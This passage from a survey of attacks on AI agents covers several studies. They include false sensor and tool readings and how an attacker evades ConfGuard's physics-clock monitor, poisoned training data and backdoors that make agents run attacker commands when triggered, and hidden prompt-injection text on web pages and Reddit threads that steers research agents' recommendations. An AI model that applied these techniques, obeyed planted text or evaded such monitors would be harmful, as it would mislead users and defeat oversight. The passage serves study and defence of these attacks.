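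From this they derive an upper limit on the damage a stealthy attacker can do with a given amount of checking. When checks are scarce, the worst attack is a few very large lies about the spots the others are least likely to visit, but when checks are frequent, small errors hidden in the noise do more harm. The language models showed no bias in which reports they re-checked, but how many they re-checked was unpredictable, so a designer who relies on this limit would do better to fix the amount of checking in advance.

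### Whether the agent notices a false number

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six language models on 24 tasks, introducing at most one fault into the tools during each run. The agents treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so in only 58.8% of trials when the tool returned a plausible wrong value, typically a number shifted by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed the false value, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault.

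AI models are only somewhat less likely to pass on a false reading when the error is large. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 14 models received altered results from a program that did arithmetic for them. They passed on the wrong number in 35.5% of cases when the error was at most a factor of two, and in 24.5% when it was larger.

Telling the model to check reduced its reliance on false results in the arithmetic study but made no difference in Kraishan's. One possible reason is that a model can redo a sum but often has no second source for a value that a tool reports. It usually has no second source for a sensor reading either.

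A model could check whether a reading is physically possible, but it may not do so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a location record that put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. It reports that models relied on a tool's verdict and missed the impossibility. A separate program can run this kind of check on every reading.

### ConfGuard's two checks

Machine maintenance is a natural place to try feeding agents false sensor readings, since developers are already building agents for it. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's test environment for industrial agents, which has drawn more than 500 submissions. These agents may depend on a predictor, a separate program that uses a machine's recent sensor readings to estimate how long it will last. Small changes to the readings can make these estimates badly wrong. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples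 for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), one such attack on simulated engine data roughly tripled the error of three neural-network predictors.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) extended the attack to an agent that acts on the prediction. The agent receives an estimate of a machine's remaining life in operating cycles, looks up the relevant procedure in a collection of manuals, and writes a work order for immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. The attacker wants a healthy machine serviced or a failing one left alone, and can attempt this by planting false passages in the manuals or by shifting each sensor reading by a limited amount.

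ConfGuard adds a check for each channel. The sensor check runs before the language model and relies on the fact that wear does not reverse, so a machine's remaining life never rises. It also falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If the predictor gave a machine 60 cycles ten cycles ago, it should now give about 50. ConfGuard carries the last 30 accepted predictions forward in this way, takes their median, and passes the case to a person if the new prediction differs from that median by more than a set tolerance. It also checks that the prediction isn't impossibly low. Arunkumar and colleagues call the method a physics clock.

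The second check runs after the model has answered. ConfGuard adds a margin of error to each prediction, about 28 cycles either way for the main set of simulated engines, and a fixed rule converts the resulting range into one of the three decisions. A prediction of 70 cycles gives a range of roughly 42 to 98, so the rule calls for an inspection. If a false service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement, the agent may still report the 70 cycles unchanged, and checking the number alone would not reveal the problem. ConfGuard compares the agent's decision with the rule's, rejects the order and gives the agent one more try before calling a person.

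The rule as printed can't have produced the results. It calls for immediate maintenance only if the top of the range is below 25 cycles, which would require a negative prediction. Under that rule, the reported false alarms would have been impossible with some of the defences. The figures fit a rule that uses the bottom of the range instead. The same rule seems to have been applied to all the defences, so the comparison between them should still hold.

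### Results against fixed attacks

The first tests used a static attacker, who doesn't know ConfGuard's thresholds. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and its instructions included the decision rule. The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate, and the last gives the share of attack-free cases that went to a person.

| Defence | False text changes the urgency | False text changes other details | Altered readings cause a harmful decision | Normal cases sent to a person |
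|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 29% | 18% | 54% | – |
| Provenance check | 29% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Physics clock | 26% | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Decision check | 0% | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Clock and decision check | 0% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The provenance check limits which tools the agent may use and looks for values copied from retrieved text. It did not stop the altered readings, because the resulting number came from the proper source in the proper way. However, it stopped false text from changing details such as part numbers, which ConfGuard does not protect.

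Arunkumar and colleagues count a text attack as successful when the decision departs from the rule, and the decision check rejects exactly those decisions. They point out that the zeros for urgency therefore show that the program works as designed, but don't measure how well it would withstand a cleverer text.

Used alone, the decision check raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. In 102 of the 300 attacked cases, the model had cautiously chosen an inspection when the false readings called for immediate maintenance. The check rejected the inspection because it broke the rule, and the model chose maintenance on its second try. Enforcing a rule on false data can therefore override a cautious choice that would have limited the harm.

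### Attackers who know the thresholds

An adaptive attacker knows the clock's tolerance and stays just within it. For an attacker with a single attempt, the tolerance determines the largest undetected shift, so Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the exact success rate for 10,196 stretches of data from 100 simulated engines. A simpler monitor that only tested whether the remaining life fell within a fixed range would have let the attacker trigger needless maintenance on 52.9% of healthy stretches and hide 15.1% of approaching failures. With the clock, those figures fell to 4.6% and zero, and only 2.7% of normal stretches were referred to a person.

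Two other defences worked as well or nearly as well until the attacker adapted. A statistical detector of unusual readings blocked every false alarm from the fixed attack, but an attacker who knew its threshold succeeded on 50.4% of healthy stretches. When the predictor was retrained on attacked data, the fixed attack succeeded 3.7% of the time and the adapted one 48.5%. The clock did less well on recordings from a real machine, which contained only two failures. It left 10.4% of healthy stretches open to a false alarm and 18.3% of approaching failures open to concealment.

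Gradual attacks defeat the clock more often. An attacker who lowers the prediction a little at each step stays within the tolerance, and ConfGuard adds each accepted prediction to the history it uses to judge the next one. This attack caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy stretches. Gradually raising the prediction instead hid 22.1% of approaching failures, and that figure was the same with or without the clock. The predictor limited this second attack, because small changes to the readings could push its predictions down much further than up.

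Like raising all three thermometer readings, the drift works because the attacker controls both the readings and the values used to check them. The remedy is also similar. When ConfGuard updated its reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, false alarms fell to 48.0%. They rose to 65.5% with inspections every 50 cycles, because the reference was out of date by then.

### Forcing the agent to abstain

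When the clock detects a problem, the agent abstains, making no decision and handing the case to a person. An attacker can exploit this without causing a wrong decision, by repeatedly pushing the false readings well outside the tolerance until the agent hardly decides anything. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a second, separate goal. In their test, the agent abstained on 96.1% of cases.

Earlier work on classifiers that may decline to answer had already treated rejections provoked by an attacker as a loss. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) criticizes a scoring method that lets a system reject even minutely altered inputs without penalty. Its own measure adds the loss from provoked rejections to the loss from errors.

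Arunkumar and colleagues estimate the cost of both. They assume $45 for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time, $200 for unnecessary maintenance and $50,000 for a missed failure. At a forced-abstention rate of 96.1%, the cost is about $43 per decision. That is far less than the cost of a missed failure, but the money is wasted, and planners can review only so many cases a day. The researchers also say that nuisance alarms are the reason operators switch monitoring off. An attacker might therefore force abstentions until operators switch the monitor off, then alter the readings unchecked, though the researchers did not test this.

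The attack is at least easy to notice. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated the clock so that a normal machine should send no more than 5% of its cases to a person on average, so a much higher rate across many machines at once would suggest tampering. They propose an alarm based on that rate and a cap on how many cases each machine can send, but they tested neither. Anyone who sets a cap must also decide what happens to the cases above it, since the agent has abstained on them and no person is free to look.

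## Poisoned training data and fake ratings

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system is trained on, retrieves or stores in order to change its later outputs. An attacker who poisons training data can finish before any user asks a question. Unlike text planted on a web page, which misleads only the agents that look the page up, poisoned training data can distort an answer even when the agent looks nothing up and the user supplies accurate information.

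### How fake users change a predicted rating

Online shops and film sites met this problem more than twenty years ago. Many of them predict how a person will rate an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes, so anyone who can open accounts can add false opinions, a practice called shilling. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested it on the standard nearest-neighbour method. To predict how user *u* will rate an item, the system finds the most similar users who have already rated it, called neighbours, and calculates

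*p* = r̄ᵤ + Σ *w*ᵥ(*r*ᵥ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |*w*ᵥ|

Here r̄ᵤ is the average of all *u*'s ratings. For each neighbour *v*, *r*ᵥ is *v*'s rating of this item, r̄ᵥ is *v*'s average rating, and *w*ᵥ is a weight that increases with *v*'s similarity to *u*. Subtracting r̄ᵥ corrects for neighbours who rate everything generously or harshly. If everyone has the same average, the averages cancel and the prediction is the weighted average of the neighbours' ratings.

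If five equally weighted neighbours all rate a film 2 out of 5, the predicted rating is 2. Replacing two of them with fakes that rate the film 5 raises the prediction to (2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.2, though the median is still 2. The film now ranks above one that the user would have rated 3, so a user who follows the recommendation gets a film they would rate one point lower. Fakes can demote a rival film in the same way. If five neighbours would all rate it 4, replacing two of them with fakes that rate it 1 lowers its prediction to 2.8.

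### Random, average and targeted profiles

A fake account affects a prediction only if the system picks it as a neighbour, so its other ratings have to resemble a real person's. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) lists the standard designs for fake accounts. All give the promoted item the highest possible rating, but they differ in how they rate everything else.

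| Profile | Ratings of other items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the average of all ratings on the site | The site's overall average |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | The average rating of each item |
| Targeted | Highest for items that one group likes, lowest for a random selection of others | Which items appeal to that group |

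A targeted profile resembles the people most likely to buy the item, which also makes the attack less noticeable. Lam and Riedl point out that a classical music lover would be suspicious of a recommended heavy metal album.

They tested random and average profiles on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users and tried to promote or demote 22 films. With 100 average profiles, the predicted ratings of the promoted films rose by 1.30 points on the five-point scale, and the number of these films in a typical user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11. Demotion with the same number of profiles lowered predictions by 0.96 points and cut the films' appearances in the top 40 by 75%.

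Knowing more about the existing ratings helped attackers more than adding extra fake profiles. 25 average profiles raised predictions by 1.03 points, while 100 random profiles raised them by 0.83. Films with few ratings gained the most places in users' lists. This is a particular concern for new releases, which sellers have the most to gain from promoting.

The effect also depended on the algorithm. When the system compared items instead of users, 100 average profiles raised predicted ratings by only 0.47 points. Random profiles meant to demote films on that system slightly raised the films' predicted ratings, and Lam and Riedl could not fully explain why.

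An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have noticed little, because the average prediction error never grew by more than 0.023 points. But these particular fakes would have been easy to find, since each had rated every film on the site. Lam and Riedl also searched MovieLens for real shilling, because a long-standing user was sure that new films were benefiting from it. They found none.

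Newer recommenders use language models to predict the next item from a customer's history, and attackers can also poison those histories. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that combines invented histories, in which the promoted item appears alongside popular ones, with a more attractive title for the item. The attacker first trains a stand-in model to imitate the real recommender, then uses it to find which histories and titles will best promote the item.

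### The attacker's problem in general

Shilling and the poisoning of language models have the same structure. The attacker chooses some data, the victim trains on it without knowing which parts are false, and the attacker's success depends on how the trained system behaves. As a formula, the attacker looks for the set of additions *P*, with at most *m* items, that maximises

*G*(θ̂(*P*)), where θ̂(*P*) = arg min *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *P*)

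*D* is the honest data, θ is the set of numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and *L* is the error that training tries to reduce. The expression arg min means the value of θ that makes *L* smallest. *G* measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. This is a two-level optimisation because the attacker's problem contains the victim's training problem. The attacker can influence θ only through *P*.

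Attackers can rarely solve the problem exactly, because testing even one candidate *P* would mean training a whole model, usually on data they do not have. Instead, they can use a stand-in model, as in the recommender attack above, or write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on the model to generalise from them.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach with models undergoing fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Under their *G*, the model should mention something the attacker chose, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, whenever it does one particular task, and never elsewhere. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones and tested 12 open models on writing poems from a title. Eleven of the models each mentioned the chosen item in more than 70% of poems in their most vulnerable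 setting, though the average over all settings was 38.8%. The item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, so a developer who tested the model on everything except poems would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes misbehaviour even harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, a particular string or pattern. *AlignPoison* (2026) applies the idea to product recommendations. In one experimental case, a recommender trained on clean data did not include a metal clamp in its top 50. With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the recommender ranked the clamp first for the same request. The trigger was another product, a digital caliper, so the promotion was aimed at shoppers interested in a related tool.

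Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour. They trained small language models from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoned text taught the models to run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Users at that company would include such paths in ordinary requests, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training.

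Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. After their final training, none produced the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary requests.

### About 250 documents

Language models first learn from a large amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens.

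In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the number of poisoned documents in training data can matter far more than their share of it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models with each number, which made 72 models.

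Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

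With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones.

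Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

None of these backdoors produced a biased recommendation. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and a preference for one brand could need more or fewer examples. Nor are 250 examples always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a model to make a hidden tool call. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half of the data.

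### Poisoned brand preferences

To increase sales, a company may want a model to favour its products for every customer who asks, rather than produce gibberish or favour them only after a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant such preferences during pretraining. They wrote conversations about 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, in which the assistant always favoured the same brand. These conversations and similar ones about false facts made up 0.1% of the training text for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

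The researchers then trained the models further, as developers do to make a chatbot. They used example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and pairs of answers in which one was marked as better (preference optimisation). None of this later training data contained poison. The finished chatbots still favoured the planted brands on new questions about the same products. The test compared the probabilities each chatbot assigned to answers favouring each brand, which is a more sensitive measure than counting the recommendations it would write.

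An outsider who wants to poison training data must first get text into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections. Of the web pages sampled, 3.4% had comment systems. When the researchers inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor-quality pages. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13% chance of success per page. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

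The true chance may well be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where moderators and spam filters would have removed some comments. They also tested only one developer's published filters. Advertisements did not work for this purpose, because their content did not appear in the text the crawlers collected.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller but more direct route for poisoning a model. Companies often buy it from vendors who employ thousands of remote workers, and a few of those workers could slip in biased examples. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, simulated this with 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total. In one case, the model correctly summarised an angry review of a glass that had broken and cut the customer, then suggested looking for alternatives on Gibble Shopping,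 an invented brand.

The bias grew when a second model learned from the first. Developers often train a small, cheap "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. When the attack targeted a single task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. The company that trains the student may never have handled a poisoned example, so checking its own data sources would not reveal where the bias came from. Filters for unnatural text, bias detectors and language-model reviewers failed to stop the attack.

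### Whether later training removes the effect

The effects of poisoned pretraining data have to last through everything the developer does afterwards, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand.

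| Model size | Rise after pretraining | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

These figures are for training text that was 0.1% poison. All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model could be due to chance. With only 0.001% poison, the rise in the largest model was still 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it.

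Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their backdoor lasted better in larger models. They used the same share of poison, about half a million documents, and put the models through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the company's name as the trigger, they gave each model 32 attempts at every request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. The smallest did so at least once for 13.1% of requests. The rare string was much less effective, reaching 10.5% even in the largest model.

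The form of the planted text may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues got their high rates from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a technical note saying that a certain file path calls for a certain command. When they planted example conversations instead, the rate for the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a learned belief, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the belief. Graf and colleagues' comments were all question-and-answer pairs, which are closer to the form that faded. But form can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted through conversations survived. Neither Graf's team nor Zhang's tried planting a brand preference as a plain statement of fact.

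Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the attack never succeeded. They tested these models only after fine-tuning, so the models may have lost the backdoor or never learned it. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests. These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who taught a simpler behaviour and did not put their models through the later stages of training. But they mean that the figure of 250 is weak evidence about the finished agents people use.

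An attacker can also design poisoned data to have a lasting effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for choosing the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the honest task change the model in similar directions. Later training on the honest task is then less likely to undo the backdoor.

Ordinary training can shift brand preferences without any attacker. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models tend to say Nike when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one, and the brand named differed from the brand recommended in 26 of the 42 categories. In three openly documented training processes, preference optimisation moved the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, even though the data for that stage contained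 almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge which answers are better pass on their own preferences. A planted preference therefore has to survive a training stage that itself changes brand preferences. A model's sudden preference for an obscure brand is also weak evidence of poisoning, because Parikh found that most of the brands models recommend in place of the market leader are niche or specialist ones.

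## Text planted on pages that research agents read

Many AI systems look things up while they answer, so text planted on a web page can reach them much sooner than poisoned training data, which has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. An attacker could therefore use planted text to promote a product launched last week. Such text is a seeded signal, which is content placed where an AI system is likely to read it, with the aim of shifting what the system concludes.

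### From a search to an answer

The basic method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever converts the question and every text in a collection into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It adds the *k* texts most similar to the question to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. A web-search assistant works similarly, except that a search engine selects the pages and the model often splits the user's question into several simpler searches.

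The retriever selects only a small number of texts, *k*. Experiments often set *k* to five, even when the collection holds millions of texts. An attacker's text therefore only has to be among those few and then influence the model's answer.

### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners have an honest reason to care about these answers, because people who get an answer from an AI system may never visit the site it came from. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing a page so that it features more prominently in AI-written answers. A page's rank no longer measures its prominence, since an answer can cite one page in a single sentence and another in five. They used a page's share of the answer instead:

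visibility of page *i* = Σ_{s cites i} |*s*| · e^{−pos(*s*)/*n*} / Σ_{all s} |*s*|

Here |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its position and *n* is the number of sentences. The exponential factor gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read.

For each test question, a language model edited one of the top five Google results, and GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from all five. Adding quotations raised the edited page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Repeating search keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, lowered the share from 19.3% to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

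The 40% gain in visibility that marketers often attribute to such edits is not a general rule, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. It was the best result on one measure in one set-up, and simple edits transfer poorly to other systems. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), simple edits did not consistently beat the unedited page, and on one system they cut its visibility from 5.20% to between 2.75% and 3.72%. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) adds that ChatGPT may retrieve a page without citing it, and that the sources vary when someone repeats a question.

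The visibility formula counts words, so an invented statistic can raise a page's score as much as a true one. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the editing model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. High visibility doesn't imply a recommendation, though, because an answer could spend three sentences on a product and advise against buying it.

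### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a model to give a specific wrong answer to a specific question, such as "Tim Cook" when someone asks who runs OpenAI. They derived two conditions for the attack to work. The retriever has to select the planted text for that question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. They met each condition with a separate part of the text. The first part was the question itself, which guaranteed a close match, and the second was a short false passage written by a language model.

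The attack worked best when the planted texts combined the question with a false passage. In a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, five copies of the question alone were retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Five false passages without the question produced it in 69% of cases, and the combination did so in 97%. In two other collections, the larger of which held 8.8 million texts, the combination succeeded in 99% and 91% of cases.

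These figures are less surprising than the size of the collection makes them seem. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever selected five, of which 4.8 on average were the attacker's, so the model received almost no other texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), readers rated 56.7% of the planted texts as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary documents, though a more carefully worded attack lowered the rate to 14.7%.

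### When every seller manipulates

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested commercial products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They put up 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. On some pages, text too small and pale for a person to notice told the assistant to recommend only the page's product. This was indirect prompt injection, but openly promotional text without an instruction sometimes worked too.

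When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it in 34.0% of answers without the hidden text and 59.4% with it. The real cameras' rate was 57.9%. When two similar invented cameras competed, the hidden text made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend the attacker's camera as the other. Bing had always recommended both before the attack, so the attacker's lead came entirely from answers that left out the rival.

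Competitors can do the same, so Nestaas and colleagues had four sellers compete and varied how many of them attacked. Let *A*(*k*) be how often the assistant recommends a seller who attacks when *k* of the other three also attack, and *H*(*k*) the rate for a seller who stays honest. They found that

*A*(*k*) > *H*(*k*) for every *k*, but *A*(3) < *H*(0)

The four sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but when all four attack, each does worse than if none had. They can all lose at once because an assistant may recommend several products or none. Perplexity, running Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks, which also left users worse off.

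*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the same sellers competing repeatedly, where they may hold back from attacks because they fear retaliation. In this model, capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate, probably because the cap also weakens retaliation. The paper instead proposes making manipulation increasingly expensive and rewarding sellers with a long record of honesty.

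A seller can also plant the attack on a site other than its own. Nestaas and colleagues hid text on one site to promote another, and Bing followed the hidden text in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of the successful attempts, the answer didn't mention the page with the hidden text, which would make it easy for the seller to deny involvement.

In most of these tests, the researchers told the assistants to search the researchers' own site, because the invented pages, like those of a newly opened shop, ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. A real attacker would first have to get the pages into ordinary search results.

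### Why many questions lead to the same page

An attacker can avoid having to get a new page ranked by adding text to one that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests this on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. User-generated content means pages that the public can add text to, such as forums and wikis. Anyone can comment on a popular Reddit thread, and an agent may retrieve that thread for years.

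An attacker can't predict how a user will word a question or which searches the agent will run. But searches on one topic tend to return the same popular pages however they are worded, especially when the user wants to know about other people's experiences, such as cancelling a broadband contract. Dozens of searches may look like a broad survey of the web but return the same few threads.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with a page's recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. For a page *u* and a set *Q* of questions on one topic,

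ρ(*u*; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_{q∈Q} **1**[*u* ∈ *R*(*q*)]

where *R*(*q*) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question *q*, and **1**[…] is 1 if *u* is among them and 0 otherwise. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that page's recurrence was 1.

They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cryptocurrency, through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions.

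### Exposure and mention

For each topic, Zhang and colleagues targeted the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unaltered runs. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and added a sentence whenever that page appeared. They planted nothing on the live web, to avoid misleading real people.

The sentence promoted something that doesn't exist, so its name could not get into a report by any other route. If *E* is exposure, the event that the altered page reaches the agent, and *M* is a mention of the invented name in the report, then *M* never happened without *E*, and

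Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*M* | *E*]

How often an agent receives planted text depends mostly on the search engine, and how often it then mentions the invented name depends mostly on the agent itself. With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the name in 50.6% of those, or about 30.7% of all runs.

The planted sentence was only about 13 words long, but it made up roughly a third of the altered text. The agents could not open Reddit pages directly and worked from the search engine's snippets, the short extracts under each link, which typically have about 25 words. The simulation assumed that the search engine would include the planted sentence in its snippet, although it might well choose another part of a long thread.

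A second test removed that assumption by giving the agents full Reddit threads of about 1,000 words, with a planted passage of about 130 words at the end. The passage made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The table gives the rate of exposure, the rate of mention among exposed runs, and the resulting share of all runs with a mention.

| Agent | One page, snippets | Three pages, snippets | Three pages, full threads |
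|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% × 50.6% ≈ 30.7% | 66.1% × 61.9% ≈ 40.9% | 35.7% × 52.5% ≈ 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% × 48.6% ≈ 37.1% | 87.5% × 52.4% ≈ 45.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% ≈ 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% × 37.8% ≈ 21.7% | 78.7% × 41.7% ≈ 32.8% | 61.7% × 29.7% ≈ 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the full-thread results with the one-page snippet test and find only modest declines in how often agents mentioned the invented name once they had seen the planted text. A fairer comparison is between the two three-page tests, where that rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points for every agent, even though the planted passage was ten times as long. Surrounding the planted text with genuine discussion therefore reduces mentions, but all three agents still mentioned the name in at least 18% of runs.

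### Differences between agents and topics

The agents handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM copies every snippet into its notes, and it cited a planted page in every run in which it received one. STORM simulates conversations between experts with different perspectives, who may or may not pick up a given snippet. OmniThink uses only the three passages most similar to the section it is writing, which filtered out more of the planted text.

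Topic mattered even more. Agents exposed to praise for an invented roadside-assistance company mentioned it in 45% to 100% of runs, but those exposed to praise for an invented cryptocurrency mentioned it in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar towing firm fits into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown currency arouses suspicion. The attack rarely got started for muscle-building and weight-loss supplements because few user-generated pages recurred. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so the percentages are rough.

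The agents sometimes made the planted claim stronger. The attacker wrote one sentence telling readers to choose Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, for the best Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report described the restaurant as "highly recommended", though only the attacker had recommended it. In the full-thread test, OmniThink praised Sol Azteca's recipes and cited the websites of two real restaurants as sources.

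A mention can still be harmless. The first report listed Sol Azteca after several real restaurants, and a user who picked one of those lost nothing. In another report, an invented dating app was the top choice. The mention rate counts both reports equally, so it doesn't measure how much worse the recommendations became.

### More varied questions

The 176 questions were less varied than the number suggests. They came from 16 basic questions, each with ten rewordings, and rewordings of one question naturally lead to the same pages. A later test used 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts about supplements and drugs with little evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions, and the invented compound appeared in 46 reports:

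99/460 × 46/99 = 21.5% × 46.5% = 10%

In the main test, Co-STORM's figures were 60.6% and 50.6%. Almost all of the drop was in exposure. When the text reached the agent, it got into nearly half of the reports in both tests. The variety of users' questions therefore seems to limit this attack more than the agent's judgement does.

### Commercial systems and newer models

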